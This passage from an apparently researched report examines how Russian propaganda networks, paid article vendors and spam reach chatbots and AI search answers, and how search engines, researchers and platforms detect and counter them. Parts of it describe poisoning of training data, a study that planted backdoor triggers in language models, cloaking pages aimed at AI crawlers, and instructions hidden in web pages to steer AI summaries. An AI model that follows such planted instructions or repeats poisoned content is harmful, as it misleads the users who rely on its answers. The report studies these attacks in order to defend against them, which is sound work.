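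Results also depend on which chatbots are tested. NewsGuard later tested chatbots on a fabricated recording of Igor Grosu, the speaker of Moldova's parliament, comparing Moldovans to a flock of sheep (Euronews, 2025). Mistral, Claude, Pi, Copilot, Meta's chatbot and Perplexity repeated the claim as fact, and several linked to Pravda sites. Of these six, only Copilot was among the four chatbots that Alyukov and colleagues tested, so their 5% figure may be low partly because they left out chatbots that did badly elsewhere.

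The 416 answers also provide less information than 416 independent answers would, because they came from only 13 questions and repeated answers from the same chatbot mostly agreed. The effective sample size is closer to 52, the number of combinations of question and chatbot. That is enough to conclude that these four products did not usually repeat such claims in April 2025, but not enough to estimate a precise rate.

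Timing may explain some of the remaining difference. Chatbots once declined to answer many questions about recent events. By August 2025 they answered all of NewsGuard's prompts, usually by searching the web. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) quotes NewsGuard's view that this change made them more likely to spread falsehoods during breaking news. NPR asked its questions up to seven months after the stories first appeared, and NewsGuard had already fact-checked all of the stories. Full Fact asked just before publishing its corrections, when fewer reliable sources were probably available.

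These audits can't estimate how often people receive propaganda in ordinary use, because they all started with claims already known to be false. Google's complaint that NPR's questions were "rare" is fair in this respect, but people do ask such questions when they have heard a rumour. The results also don't directly apply to automated summaries. Asking a chatbot whether something happened can prompt it to check, whereas a pipeline that condenses news articles may not prompt the model to check their claims.

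### Data voids and deliberate flooding

Alyukov and colleagues attributed most of the Pravda citations to data voids, where a chatbot cites Pravda because it can find nothing better. They tested this by comparing broad questions with narrow ones, reasoning that successful grooming would have produced Pravda citations for both.

| Type of question | Answers | Answers citing Pravda |
|---|---|---|
| Broad claims that major media had debunked, such as whether NATO forces fight in Ukraine | 96 | 0 |
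| Claims from NewsGuard's audit, such as whether Zelensky banned Truth Social | 160 | 14 (9%) |
| Details taken from Pravda stories, such as whether the Pentagon supervises 13 weapons laboratories in Armenia | 160 | 20 (13%) |

This is good evidence that Pravda sites appear mainly when few other sources address a question, but it depends heavily on one product. Copilot gave 28 of the 34 answers that cited Pravda, Grok gave the other six, and ChatGPT and Gemini gave none.

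The table also doesn't show what caused most of the false answers. Gemini produced about 14 of the 21 answers that supported disinformation, yet it cited no Pravda pages. Its errors could have come from other websites, training or guesswork. Only four of the 416 answers used a Pravda link to support a false claim. In the other 30 answers that cited Pravda, the chatbots usually warned that the claim was unverified or associated it with disinformation, though about a third presented the sites as one side of "conflicting reports".

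A larger study of citations also found that chat assistants cite propaganda sites, but only as a small share of their sources. In *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants*, Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2025) asked four assistants about 100 claims, sometimes posing as a fact-checker and sometimes as a believer. On the war in Ukraine, low-credibility sites made up 1.5% to 4.6% of the rated sources, depending on the assistant. The team found about 130 citations of disinformation sites on this topic and tied roughly three-quarters of them to Russian propaganda outlets such as News Pravda. When GPT-5 used its slower "thinking" mode, the low-credibility share fell from 3.0% to 0.8%.

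Data voids and deliberate manipulation would both produce the pattern in the table. A network trying to influence search would have its best chance on narrow questions, because it can't outrank the world's major news organisations on broad ones. VIGINUM saw the same pattern on Google in October 2023, before most chatbots could search the web. The French Pravda site didn't appear among the first results for "France Ukraine", but it came top for "leader palestine syndicate".

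Propagandists can also create a void by inventing something that nobody else has reason to mention, as happened with the rabies hoax. In January 2025 Russian state media claimed that a Danish F-16 pilot called Jepp Hansen had died in a strike on the Ukrainian city of Kryvyi Rih. Denmark's military denied having such an instructor. According to Sadeghi, the name was previously associated only with an obscure nineteenth-century immigrant to the United States, so a search for the pilot would mostly have found the false story. You.com and Meta's chatbot both repeated the claim.

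Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that a campaign could target data voids, but they doubt that Pravda does. They argue that if it did, it would concentrate on obscure subjects instead of copying everything its sources publish. This is a reasonable argument against careful targeting, but copying everything takes little effort, and an operator who translates thousands of stories a day will fill some voids without knowing in advance which ones chatbots will search.

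The two explanations imply different remedies. If missing information is the main problem, publishing reliable articles should help. A study by Morgan Wack and other researchers, described by Abu-Fadel, found that models rejected 93% of false narratives that at least one certified fact-checker had addressed, compared with 76% of the others. Fact-checkers tend to choose prominent claims, though, and these also attract other coverage, so the fact-checks may not have caused the whole difference.

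Full Fact's trial comes closer to a before-and-after test. All the models that had accepted the fake Ryanair picture gave correct answers after Full Fact published its article, and some corrected answers on other subjects cited its work. But five of the six errors recorded after publication had persisted from before. Two Gemini models, for example, still said that an AI-generated image of Earth, supposedly from the Artemis II mission, was real.

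Blocking the Pravda sites may not stop chatbots from repeating Russian propaganda. In May 2025 NewsGuard found that some chatbots had stopped citing Pravda but still repeated Russian falsehoods, now with links to other propaganda sites. Sadeghi, who edits NewsGuard's coverage of AI and foreign influence, concludes that how widely a narrative has spread matters more than any one source. NewsGuard has a commercial interest in this conclusion, since it sells AI companies data on debunked claims as well as lists of sites. But the conclusion also follows from how the network works, because the state media and Telegram channels that Pravda copies stay online when a chatbot blocks the copies.

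Researchers still don't know how much the Pravda network adds to propaganda that would have been online anyway. To find out, they would have to ask the same system the same questions twice, with and without the network's pages in its search index. The companies that run the indexes could do this fairly easily.

### Propaganda in training data

Everything so far could have happened through web search. Propaganda can also reach a model through its training data, and blocking a website can't remove it from there.

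Researchers worried about this before the Pravda sites opened. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), Carlini and colleagues pointed out that some training collections are lists of web addresses, whose content each developer downloads later. Anyone who buys the expired domains on such a list can change what developers receive. They estimated that $60 would have been enough to control 0.01% of two popular image collections.

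Pravda's pages have reached one major source of training data. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) found 37 articles from the English-language Pravda site in Common Crawl, the public web archive, in November 2024, and about 40,000 a year later. The site gives crawlers a directory of its pages, which makes them easy to collect. But a single monthly crawl contains about 2 billion pages, 50,000 times as many. Developers also filter the archive before using it, so a page in Common Crawl may never reach a model.

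DFRLab tried to detect propaganda inside a model by giving Meta's Llama 3.1 405B the opening of an article and checking whether it continued with the original text. It couldn't usefully test Pravda this way, because the model's training data ended in December 2023, before most Pravda articles existed. Its tests of other propaganda had mixed results:

| Material | In Common Crawl | Did the model reproduce it? |
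|---|---|---|
| Article by the Russian broadcaster RT about US "biolabs" in Ukraine | Archived at least 17 times in 2023 | Almost word for word |
| Reliable Russian News, part of Russia's Doppelgänger operation | Nearly 10,000 pages | No |
| Articles on sites in Glassbridge, a pro-China network | Empty pages, because the crawler doesn't run the scripts that load the text | No |
| A Chinese state broadcaster's press release on Glassbridge sites | Readable text | Almost word for word |

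The number of pages on a site was evidently a poor predictor of what the model memorised. Repetition of the same text may matter more, and Meta's filters may have removed Reliable Russian News. Memorising an article also doesn't mean a model will repeat its claims as fact. A model that can complete RT's article may still answer that the biolabs story is false, because it was also trained on articles debunking the story. DFRLab predicts that the growing volume of Pravda content will "almost certainly" skew answers on subjects important to Russian foreign policy, but its tests didn't measure any such change.

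In October 2025 Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 malicious documents could plant a backdoor, a hidden response to a particular trigger, in models with up to 13 billion parameters. The models produced gibberish when given a certain phrase and otherwise behaved normally. The number of documents needed hardly changed with the size of the model. People often cite this experiment as proof that a little propaganda is enough to change a chatbot's answers. DFRLab summarises it as compromising a model's answers, which is broader than what the experiment tested.

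It is misleading to compare the 250 documents with the Pravda site's pages in Common Crawl, which were 160 times as numerous. The trigger phrase appeared almost nowhere else in the training data, while claims about NATO or Zelensky compete with a vast amount of other text. An invented name such as Jepp Hansen is more like the trigger, because few other documents mention it. Planted text might therefore teach a model a false story about an obscure name long before it changed the model's answers about the war, but the experiment didn't test factual claims of either kind.

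Some developers already filter propaganda out. *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Latvian company Tilde trained a model for 34 European languages. Citing research on Russian propaganda in AI systems, the developers used blacklists of websites banned in the EU. These lists need constant updating because networks like Pravda repeatedly move to new addresses. The developers still found anti-Ukrainian propaganda, so they sorted the remaining Russian text into 200 topics and removed those with keywords about geopolitics, history, war or LGBT issues. This eliminated about 5% of the Russian documents, surely including some honest reporting and history. That figure does not measure how much the model's answers improved.

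The best evidence that states can influence models through training comes from countries where the government has controlled the media for many years. NPR describes a Nature study in which models gave more positive answers about China's government and leaders when asked in Chinese than in English. The pattern also appeared for other countries with little media freedom. A government that controls most of the news in a language has far more influence over a model's training data in that language than a network of copied articles has over its training data in English.

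However, a model's training text doesn't always predict its political answers in a simple way. In *Friend or Foe?*, Kamińska and Klynina (2026) compared four models built on the same base, including one adapted for Ukrainian speakers and one for Russian speakers. They asked each about ten disputed wartime narratives in three languages. When asked in Russian, the Ukrainian-oriented model resisted Russian disinformation least, and the Russian-oriented model rejected it most strongly. Developers therefore need to test a model's answers in every language its readers use to know how it handles propaganda.

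## How can spam sites and coordinated networks be detected?

Tilde's developers used blacklists to keep Russian propaganda sites out of their training data, but someone has to find a site before blacklisting it. Search engines and platforms are best placed to find these sites because they can compare millions of pages and accounts before any reach a model. *A Survey on Adversarial Information Retrieval on the Web* (Farooq, 2019) divides web spam into text tricks, link tricks, and tricks that hide a page's real content. By 2006, researchers had a way of detecting each kind.

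### Text that looks wrong

Early spam pages often read badly because spammers would, for example, repeat one paragraph many times or fill a page with popular search terms. Ntoulas, Najork and colleagues (2006), in *Detecting Spam Web Pages through Content Analysis*, looked for statistical signs of such text. They inspected 17,168 English pages from Microsoft's MSN Search by hand and judged 2,364 of them (13.8%) to be spam.

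One useful sign of spam was how much a page shrank when compressed. A compression program stores a repeated passage once and refers back to it, so repetitive pages shrink the most. The typical page shrank to about half its size. Of the pages that shrank to a quarter of their original size or less, 70% were spam.

Another sign was how common a page's word sequences were. For a page containing *k* overlapping three-word sequences, the score is:

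*L* = −(1/*k*) Σ log *P*(*s*)

Here *P*(*s*) is the share of all three-word sequences in the collection that match *s*, and the sum covers the sequences on the page. Random words produce rare sequences and a high score, while repeated stock phrases produce a low one. Spam was more common at both ends of the range.

No feature worked well alone. Compression, the best of them, found only 28% of the spam. A decision tree, which puts each page through a series of yes/no tests, combined all the features and classified 95.4% of pages correctly. It flagged 2,304 pages as spam, but 364 of them, about one in six, were legitimate. Combining ten trees reduced the number of legitimate pages flagged to 199.

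An LLM writes ordinary sentences in an ordinary order, so its articles should fall in the middle of all these ranges. The false report about Tarnbrook Valves would probably pass all of these tests.

### Trust passed along links

Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen (2004), in *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank*, ignored the text and used links. They reasoned that good sites seldom link to bad ones. If people check a few sites by hand, software can pass trust from those sites to the ones they link to, then onward, with less trust at each step:

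*t*(*p*) = α Σ *t*(*q*)/ω(*q*) + (1 − α) *d*(*p*)

The sum covers every site *q* that links to site *p*. Each site *q* divides its trust equally among the ω(*q*) sites it links to. The constant α, 0.85 in the TrustRank experiments, weakens trust at each step. In the last term, *d*(*p*) gives the hand-checked sites equal shares of a starting trust that totals 1, and it is zero for all other sites. PageRank, the older algorithm that TrustRank builds on, gives every site the same starting value, so it measures how well connected a site is regardless of whether anyone has checked it.

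Suppose someone has checked only one site, a news agency. The agency links to a trade paper and a business forum. Forum members have posted links to the trade paper and to the fake regional paper that reported Tarnbrook's insolvency. An honest village newspaper links to the agency, but nobody links to the village newspaper. When the calculation starts from the agency, the scores settle after three rounds.

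| Site | Calculation | Score | Relative to the agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| News agency | 0.15 × 1 | 0.150 | 100% |
| Trade paper | 0.85 × (0.150/2 + 0.064/2) | 0.091 | 61% |
| Business forum | 0.85 × 0.150/2 | 0.064 | 43% |
| Fake regional paper | 0.85 × 0.064/2 | 0.027 | 18% |
| Village newspaper | No incoming links | 0 | 0% |

The ranking is sensible at the top of the table, but a single forum post lifted the fake paper above an honest one. Gyöngyi and colleagues knew about both problems. They warned that spammers post links on unmoderated message boards, and more than 13 million of the 31 million sites in their data had no incoming links.

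Their method still worked well for prominent sites. They chose 178 trusted sites from 1,250 candidates, accepting only those that an identifiable body, such as a university or company, was responsible for. They then judged a sample of sites from across the range of scores. The five highest-scoring groups contained almost no spam, whereas nearly 20% of the second-highest group under PageRank was spam. One of the researchers made all these judgements, so they may be biased.

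They also left 22 hosts of personal pages out of the test because each had too many writers to be judged good or bad as a whole. Reddit, Sohu and Bilibili pose the same problem on a far larger scale. A planted article there benefits from the platform's standing and needs no links of its own. Old links also keep passing trust to a site after it changes hands, as they could for The Hairpin.

### Two versions of the same page

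Cloaking means showing different content to different visitors, usually a harmless page to a search engine's crawler and a scam to people. *Cloak and Dagger* (Wang, Savage and Voelker, 2011) describes a page that appeared in Google's results for a celebrity's name. Google's crawler received text and pictures of the celebrity, while people who clicked the result reached a fake antivirus offer. The server can recognise a crawler by its network address or the browser name it sends, and can also check whether a visitor arrived from a search engine.

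Researchers detect cloaking by fetching a page twice, once posing as a crawler and once as an ordinary visitor, and comparing the results. This is difficult because legitimate pages also change between visits. A newspaper may send a shorter page to a phone, or different advertisements to another country.

Invernizzi, Thomas and colleagues, in *Cloak of Visibility*, therefore fetched each page with 11 simulated visitors and trained software to separate deceptive differences from harmless ones. The software correctly classified 95.5% of 94,946 labelled addresses, with a false positive rate of 0.9%. In Google searches for products that attract fraud, such as luxury goods and weight-loss supplements, they found that 11.7% of the top 100 results cloaked against Google's crawler. The rate for ordinary searches is presumably much lower.

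Spammers can buy tools to defeat these checks. The same team obtained ten cloaking programs priced from $167 to $13,188, and found a list of search engines' network addresses for sale at $350 a year. *PhishParrot* (2025) notes that detection gets worse when a crawler repeatedly visits from the same environment or from known ones. Automated crawls also differ systematically from people's browsing, according to *Beyond the Landing Page* (2026), so a difference between two copies justifies a closer look but doesn't prove cloaking.

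*A Whole New World* (2025) considers websites that show AI agents a different page from the one people see. Fetching a page both as an AI crawler and as a person, then comparing the results, could expose instructions that only the crawler receives, which a search for known phrases might miss. The comparison doesn't help detect paid placements, because the vendor shows everyone the same article. Someone posting from a Bilibili account also couldn't serve different versions, because they don't control Bilibili's server.

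### Following the client's name

A fluent article on a respectable platform may look normal by all these measures, but a vendor has to publish many of them and each has to name the client. Tang and colleagues used this to find the Chinese network of paid accounts. Their program, GEOHunter, works in a loop:

1. Start with the accounts that published two articles the researchers had ordered about a fictitious company.
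2. Collect each account's articles and have an LLM pick out likely clients from the titles.
3. Keep a name only if it refers to one company or brand, appears in the titles in exactly that form, is what the article promotes, and is rare in ordinary writing.
4. Search the platform for the name and record every account that has used it in a title.
5. Test those accounts, then return to step 2 with the ones that pass.

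To pass, an account must have published in 2025 or later and meet at least one of three conditions:

- It has written about two or more clients.
- One of its titles about a client is the same as another account's, or nearly so. Two titles count as nearly the same if at least half of all the different four-character sequences in them appear in both.
- It has published something about a client within a day of at least two other accounts.

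On Bilibili, searches for 461 names found 8,525 accounts. Of these, 3,574 had been active recently enough and 2,397 passed. The researchers stopped searching a platform when new network accounts averaged less than 15% of the results over the last five searches.

To estimate how many accounts they had missed, they used a method for estimating animal populations from repeated trapping, with each search counted as one night of trapping. If many accounts turn up in only one search, many others have probably turned up in none. By this estimate, they had found about 66% of the accounts that such searches could reach on Bilibili, 74% on Baijiahao and 90% on 360kuai. The estimate excludes accounts that can't be found by searching for a client's name.

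To check the test, a person labelled 72 Bilibili accounts without seeing which conditions they met, and identified 65 as part of the network and seven as ordinary. GEOHunter accepted 60 of the network accounts and five of the ordinary ones. Its precision (the share of accepted accounts that belonged to the network) and its recall (the share of network accounts that it accepted) were therefore both 60/65, or 92.3%.

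These figures are less impressive than they sound, because 65 of the 72 accounts belonged to the network, so a program that accepted every account would have had a precision of 90.3%. GEOHunter rejected only two of the seven ordinary accounts, and Tang and colleagues acknowledge that seven is too few to measure how well it excludes such accounts. It also accepted the 51 genuine news outlets that the researchers had to set aside.

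News outlets can be mistaken for coordinated networks because a regional paper that prints agency copy writes about many companies, shares headlines with other papers and publishes on the same day as they do. GEOHunter avoids most of this problem by searching only for obscure names that an article promotes. Adapting it to look for damaging stories would remove part of that protection. If Tarnbrook Valves really became insolvent, for example, six honest papers reporting it on the same day would look much like a campaign.

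The timing of the posts is better evidence that the accounts work together. For each client, the researchers measured how often an account posted in the same week as another account posting about that client, then shifted each account's calendar at random to estimate how much overlap chance would produce. On Bilibili, the median client had an overlap of 61.5%, compared with 29.4% by chance, and 98 of 175 clients had significantly more overlap than chance would produce. This result could have been circular, because GEOHunter had selected accounts partly for posting together. But about as many clients had significant overlap after the researchers removed the accounts that had qualified only through same-day posting.

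The network also copied titles between platforms more quickly and more often than independent writers would. The researchers found 363 pairs of accounts on different platforms that shared at least five titles, and the median copy within a pair appeared 32 minutes after the original.

Vendors can change their wording more easily than this behaviour. After Chinese television exposed the trade in March 2026, rankings fell from 50% of placements on the main group of Bilibili accounts in December 2025 to 18% by September. The bicycle brand's campaign changed within days. In early September, 71 of its 80 new articles were not rankings, but 16 of the 27 accounts that posted them had published rankings for the brand in August. A filter for ranked lists would have missed the new articles, while one that followed the accounts could have found many of them. A vendor could respond by giving each account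 a single client and spacing out the posts, but that would take more accounts and more time.

### Instructions left in the article

Operators who publish LLM output without reading it sometimes leave evidence in the text. *Propaganda Forensics* (Icard, Vuichard and colleagues, 2026) compared 2,646 French articles from 84 sites that imitated news outlets with 2,385 articles by human journalists from the Ouest-France press group. The imitation sites belonged to CopyCop, a covert network that rewrites real articles under invented bylines.

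One published article opened with the model's report on how it had followed ten instructions, including to rewrite the source in French, leave out any mention of other media, condemn President Macron and write positively about Putin. This is unusually direct evidence of an operator's instructions, which researchers normally have to infer.

An LLM searched all the articles for similar traces and found them on 50 of the 84 sites, but in only 238 articles (9% of the total).

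| Trace | Articles |
|---|---|
| Comments on the task or the source text | 115 |
| A claim to be an expert, in a role the prompt had assigned | 81 |
| Fragments of English | 42 |

Checking articles one at a time would therefore miss most of them, but one bad article is a good reason to examine the whole site. The counts are approximate because nobody compared the LLM's findings with a human reading. Some of the English fragments may not come from an LLM. One example, an invitation to subscribe by email, could have come from the website's software. An operator can also delete such traces automatically, so a site without them may be just as artificial.

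Overlap between articles was a second sign. Nearly 10% of the CopyCop articles shared more than half their sentences with another article in the collection, compared with 2.5% of the genuine ones. The CopyCop articles also contained far fewer quotations, as one would expect from an instruction to leave out other media.

Icard and colleagues also tried to identify the model that wrote the articles. They had LLMs rewrite each text and measured how much it changed, on the theory that LLMs change machine-written text less than human writing. Recorded Future had attributed the articles to models based on Meta's Llama 3, and the three such models in the test changed them less than they changed the genuine articles. Two models from the Mistral family did too, and one of them showed the largest difference of all, while a Google model changed the genuine articles less. The result is consistent with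 Recorded Future's attribution but can't confirm it, partly because the two collections differ in many ways besides who wrote them.

The method is too slow to screen the web. Each model needed an average of 95.5 hours on a high-end graphics processor, or about 68 seconds per article. A pipeline that checked 10,000 articles a day would need eight such processors running continuously.

### Was it written by a machine?

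Commercial detectors of machine-written text are faster. Some are classifiers trained on examples of human and machine writing. Others measure how predictable the text is to a reference model, or how its probability changes when small parts of it are altered. Icard and colleagues review the weaknesses of each type. Trained classifiers do well on familiar material but poorly on new models, subjects and languages. Predictability scores depend on the reference model, and editing the text weakens the methods that measure changes in probability. Watermarks are signals that a model adds to text as it generates it. They require whoever runs the model to cooperate, and a propagandist won't.

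No single error rate therefore describes these detectors. A figure measured on English essays from one model says little about French news from another.

When content farms are rare, even an accurate detector can flag more genuine outlets than farms. Suppose a developer screens 10,000 news sites, of which 200 are farms, with a detector that correctly classifies 95% of farms and 95% of genuine outlets. It catches 190 farms but also flags 490 of the 9,800 genuine outlets. Only 28% of the 680 flagged sites are farms, so blocking every flagged site would remove more than two genuine outlets for each farm. In the MSN Search sample, a similar accuracy gave much better results, partly because spam was seven times as common.

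The detector is still useful for deciding what to check by hand, because it narrows 10,000 sites to 680. A second test can also help if it makes different mistakes. If it is also right 95% of the time, both tests would flag about 181 farms and 25 genuine outlets, so 88% of the sites flagged by both would be farms. Two detectors that judge writing style would probably make many of the same mistakes, so combining one with a check on who owns the domain should work better.

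Even a perfect detector of machine-written text would not show a news pipeline which claims are true. It would flag an accurate LLM-written report of a council meeting and miss a lie written by a person. The fake Walmart announcement about Litecoin appeared more than a year before ChatGPT, and the Pravda sites copy posts from Telegram channels and state media that may well have human authors. Machine authorship is reasonable evidence that a site publishes cheaply and in bulk, but weak evidence about whether any one claim is true.

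Software that tries to judge truth directly can miss subtle falsehoods. For *Many Ways to Be Fake* (2026), Wang, Koneru and colleagues used LLMs to produce 6,798 fake news articles, some wholly invented and others mixing true facts with false ones. Advanced models detected nearly all the wholly invented stories but were unreliable when the falsehood was subtle and most of the article was true. The paper cites earlier work in which both LLMs and people were only about 60% accurate on fake news that people and AI had written together. The new collection contains only fake articles, so the study couldn't measure how often the same models would reject true ones.

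### Ratings of whole sites

Companies such as NewsGuard employ people to rate whole news sites. This avoids much of the difficulty of judging a single article, since an analyst can look at a site's owner, bylines and past mistakes. A pipeline can then look up the rating instantly.

The lists are incomplete, though. By July 2026, NewsGuard's list of AI-generated sites had enough entries to cover at most a quarter of the French sites that Manach counted, including link farms.

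Lists also go out of date. All 84 of the CopyCop sites that Icard and colleagues studied have since shut down, and their operators can register new domains for a few dollars each. Some of the sites impersonated Le Monde and other real newspapers, so software that looks up a publication's name instead of its exact web address could give the imitation the real paper's rating.

A developer also has to decide what to do with sites that nobody has rated. Accepting them lets in each new fake site until an analyst finds it. Rejecting them excludes small honest publications, which may be the only ones that cover a firm like Tarnbrook Valves, much as TrustRank gave the village newspaper a score of zero.

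Site ratings work worst where many authors publish on one domain. With a single score for Reddit or Baijiahao, a careful expert and a paid account would get the same rating, so individual accounts have to be rated instead.

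## What have search engines, platforms and regulators done?

A search engine that finds a spam site can rank it lower or leave it out of its results. Google mostly uses software for this, but its staff also review some sites and impose penalties called manual actions. AI Overviews and AI Mode draw on Google's index, so ranking a page lower or leaving it out can also keep it out of their answers.

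### From Panda to the rules of 2024

In February 2011 Google changed its ranking to push down sites with thin or copied articles. Google estimated that the change, known as Panda, noticeably affected 11.8% of US searches. It also roughly halved the visits that ad-filled news sites received from Google over the six weeks that researchers measured.

*Is Google Getting Worse?* (Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues, 2024) followed 7,392 product-review searches on Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo for a year. Google's updates noticeably reduced spam, but most of the effect was short-lived. The study didn't cover news, and it ended before Google's next major rule change.

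Google introduced rules against three practices in March 2024. Its current policy defines scaled content abuse as a case where "many pages are generated for the primary purpose of manipulating search rankings". The rule applies whether people or software write the pages. Expired domain abuse is buying an expired domain and reusing it "primarily to manipulate search rankings". The site reputation policy covers third-party material that appears on a site "mainly because of that host's already-established ranking signals", such as a casino page on a medical website.

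Google later reported that its results contained 45% less low-quality, unoriginal content, slightly more than the 40% reduction it had predicted. Outsiders can't check this figure without knowing how Google judged quality. The rules didn't catch everything, since National Today had 850,000 pages of machine-written local news in the index two years later.

Google's current policies cover most of the methods of planting text, but enforcing them takes judgement.

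| Planted text | Rule that seems to apply | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Invisible instruction on a page | Hidden text | The examples are about styling, such as white text on white, and don't mention code comments |
| Thousands of rewritten news stories | Scaled content abuse | Google has to decide whether the pages add value |
| AI articles at a closed newspaper's address | Expired domain abuse | The buyer may claim to be reviving the paper |
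| Paid article on a respected news site | Site reputation policy | Advertorials meant for the site's own readers are allowed |
| Promotional comment in a forum | User-generated spam | The forum's moderators usually have to find it |
| One false report that Tarnbrook Valves is insolvent | Scam and fraud | Someone has to know that the report is false |

The last rule covers "intentionally displaying false information about a business or service". Google says it uses automated systems to look for such pages, but these systems would have little evidence that a page about Tarnbrook's finances was false if no other page covered them.

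Google doesn't normally apply its site reputation policy to press-release wires, syndicated articles or forums, though its other spam rules still cover them. Penalising a newspaper for printing agency copy would make no sense, but syndication also carried BNN's story onto MSN, and a press-release wire carried the Litecoin hoax into newsrooms.

### The spam policy reaches AI answers

Google used to define spam as content meant to deceive users or manipulate its systems "in order to rank highly". On May 15, 2026, it added "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search" to the definition. PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, points out that the change extended existing rules to AI answers and introduced no new ones.

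The new wording still closes a gap. Suppose a Tarnbrook employee hides an instruction in a page to leave a recall out of any summary. Because the instruction doesn't help the page rank, the employee could have argued that the old definition didn't cover it. The new definition clearly does if the target is Google's AI answer. It helps a credit insurer that uses its own summariser only if the insurer searches through Google and Google drops the page.

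Microsoft and Google have classed the planted prompts behind some "Summarize with AI" buttons as spam, according to PPC Land's interview with the search consultant Lily Ray. One unnamed company told Ray that its performance improved almost immediately after it removed the buttons, but this is a single case, and rankings change for many reasons.

Since April 2026, a public report of a violation can also lead Google to take manual action, according to its *Latest documentation updates*. Journalists and researchers could provide useful evidence this way, though rivals can also report each other.

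A global spam update followed in June, and Search Engine Roundtable (2026) reported that another was released and completed in August. By early October there had been four spam updates in 2026. Frequent updates should help if each one works only briefly, because they give new tricks less time to earn money. But nobody has published a measurement of how much planted text the August update removed from AI answers.

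Google also revised some of its advice. On October 1 it told publishers that it is "critical to manually factcheck and review all AI-generated content" before publication. Nota News also promised editorial oversight, but its sites still ran copied stories, so the effect of such advice depends on whether anyone enforces it.

### Did self-ranking lists stop working?

Google's response has been measured best for self-promotional listicles, the marketing trade's name for ranked lists in which a company puts itself first. For example, the maker of a help desk program might publish "the ten best help desk programs" with its own at number one.

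In January 2026, sites with many self-promotional lists began to lose visitors from Google. In *Is Google Finally Cracking Down on Self-Promotional Listicles?*, Ray saw this as an early sign of a crackdown, and later analysed more than 40 affected sites. Some had published hundreds or thousands of lists. Most had also published AI-written articles in bulk, so it isn't clear which practice Google was acting against.

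*Has Google demoted listicles?* (Indig, 2026) covers a much broader sample of 60,000 searches, made over 47 hours in August. Google still returned at least one list of any kind in the top ten for 55.1% of them. Indig compared 2,400 of the searches with results from January to see what had changed. The ranges allow for uncertainty about which pages were lists.

| | January | August |
|---|---|---|
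| First result is a list | 18.9–20.2% | 15.1–15.6% |
| List among the top three | 35.9–39.0% | 32.0–33.0% |

Lists had lost some of the best positions, but companies' own lists didn't seem to be the ones losing them. PPC Land's *Vendor listicles gain 38% median traffic since Google's January demotion* (2026) reports that estimated traffic rose for 62% of companies' own lists, with a median gain of 38%. If Indig identified these lists from the August results, the sample would leave out any that Google had already removed, and the remaining lists would naturally appear to be doing well. Google may also have penalized only a small group of flagrant sites, which would fit both Indig's data and Ray's.

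For *Why Calling Yourself the Best Could Be Helping Your Competitors Win*, Ray then chose 100 questions about the best business software and collected Google's AI Overviews for them on April 15, May 15 and June 8, 2026. Claude, an AI model, extracted the data through a tool from the search-data company Ahrefs. Eighty of the questions produced an AI Overview. These answers cited 323 self-ranking lists, but in 224 cases (69%) they didn't recommend the company that had written the list.

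According to *Google AI Overviews cut self-ranking listicle citations 38%, Lily Ray finds* (Rijo, 2026), AI Overviews cited self-ranking listicles 38% less by October, and answers that did cite one didn't recommend its author 83% of the time. If the 38% fall is measured from June, every 100 citations in June would have dropped to 62 in October. The number that came with a recommendation of the author would have dropped from 31 to about 11.

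That would be a large change, but it is hard to attribute to Google's enforcement. The study has no comparison group, such as independent reviews cited in answers to the same questions. If AI Overviews began citing fewer pages, or Ahrefs changed how it collects answers, self-ranking lists would have lost citations along with other pages. The questions also cover one industry where these lists are unusually common. In Indig's data, companies' own lists reached the top ten for 46.2% of business software searches but only 3.3% of searches about food. In *Prediction*, Ray (2026), who sells advice to companies that Google has penalised, used the findings to argue that another large update was coming.

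The 69% and 83% figures are even weaker evidence of whether the lists work. Most of the companies left out were obscure, and Google might never have recommended them anyway. Ray suggests that a list can act as a vote for the competitors it mentions, but those included Asana and Zendesk, which probably didn't need the lists to be recommended.

Other data suggest that the lists still help the companies that publish them. *Self-ranked brands gain AI recommendations from 4% to 7%, Scrunch finds* (Rijo, 2026) reports figures from Scrunch, an AI-visibility company. AI answers that cited a brand's own list mentioned the brand 39% of the time and recommended it 7% of the time, compared with 19% and 4% for other answers. Publishing a list could therefore help a company even if most answers that cite it don't recommend the company. However, the figures show only an association, because an answer is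 more likely to cite a company's list when the company is relevant to the question.

Indig cites data from another firm, Peec, that showed no demotion of self-promotional lists in the citations of six AI products, including AI Overviews. Indig published that in August, before Ray's October figure, so Google may have changed something in between. One of the two datasets may also be misleading.

A 38% fall in citations would matter little to someone who pays a dollar a post. None of these measurements concerns news. The closest equivalent in news is Google's removal of National Today's local news directory, which was far more effective, but Google acted only after reporters had exposed the site.

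### AI companies that search for themselves

Google's decisions also affect other companies' products. When National Today disappeared from Google, it also disappeared from almost all the ChatGPT answers that Gabe rechecked. *Why Calling Yourself The Best Could Be Helping Your Competitors Win* summarizes Ray's research on 11 sites that lost visibility on Google. Their citations in AI products tended to fall too, most of all in ChatGPT. The two findings agree, but 11 sites chosen because they had lost traffic are a weak basis for a general rule.

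AI companies have also made changes. According to research that Indig cites, ChatGPT cited lists of all kinds 30% less in January 2026 than in December 2025, and Wikipedia and Reddit took up the lost share. The shift to Reddit has a drawback, because a company's list appears under the company's name, while a Reddit comment may come from someone the company has paid.

Some chatbots warn the user instead of removing the source. When Ray asked about the best SEO experts, Claude often pointed out that the field was full of spam, and Google's AI Overview mentioned "self-proclaimed experts". Such a warning makes sense for a subject notorious for self-promotion, but a chatbot would have no reason to add one to an answer about, for example, a valve manufacturer.

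Since May 2026, Google has also been extending "preferred sources", which lets readers choose favourite outlets, to AI Overviews and AI Mode. This might help when those outlets cover a story, but its effect on planted text is unknown.

### Forums and their moderators

Platforms that host other people's writing can delete planted text at its source. Google updated its advice to these platforms in October 2026 to cover "tools that let users publish shared pages, generated content, or web apps", as Schwartz (2026) reports in *Google Updates User-Generated Spam Guidance To Specify Tools & More*. Many AI products let users publish an answer or a small program as a public page on the product's own domain, which gives spammers free hosting on a reputable site.

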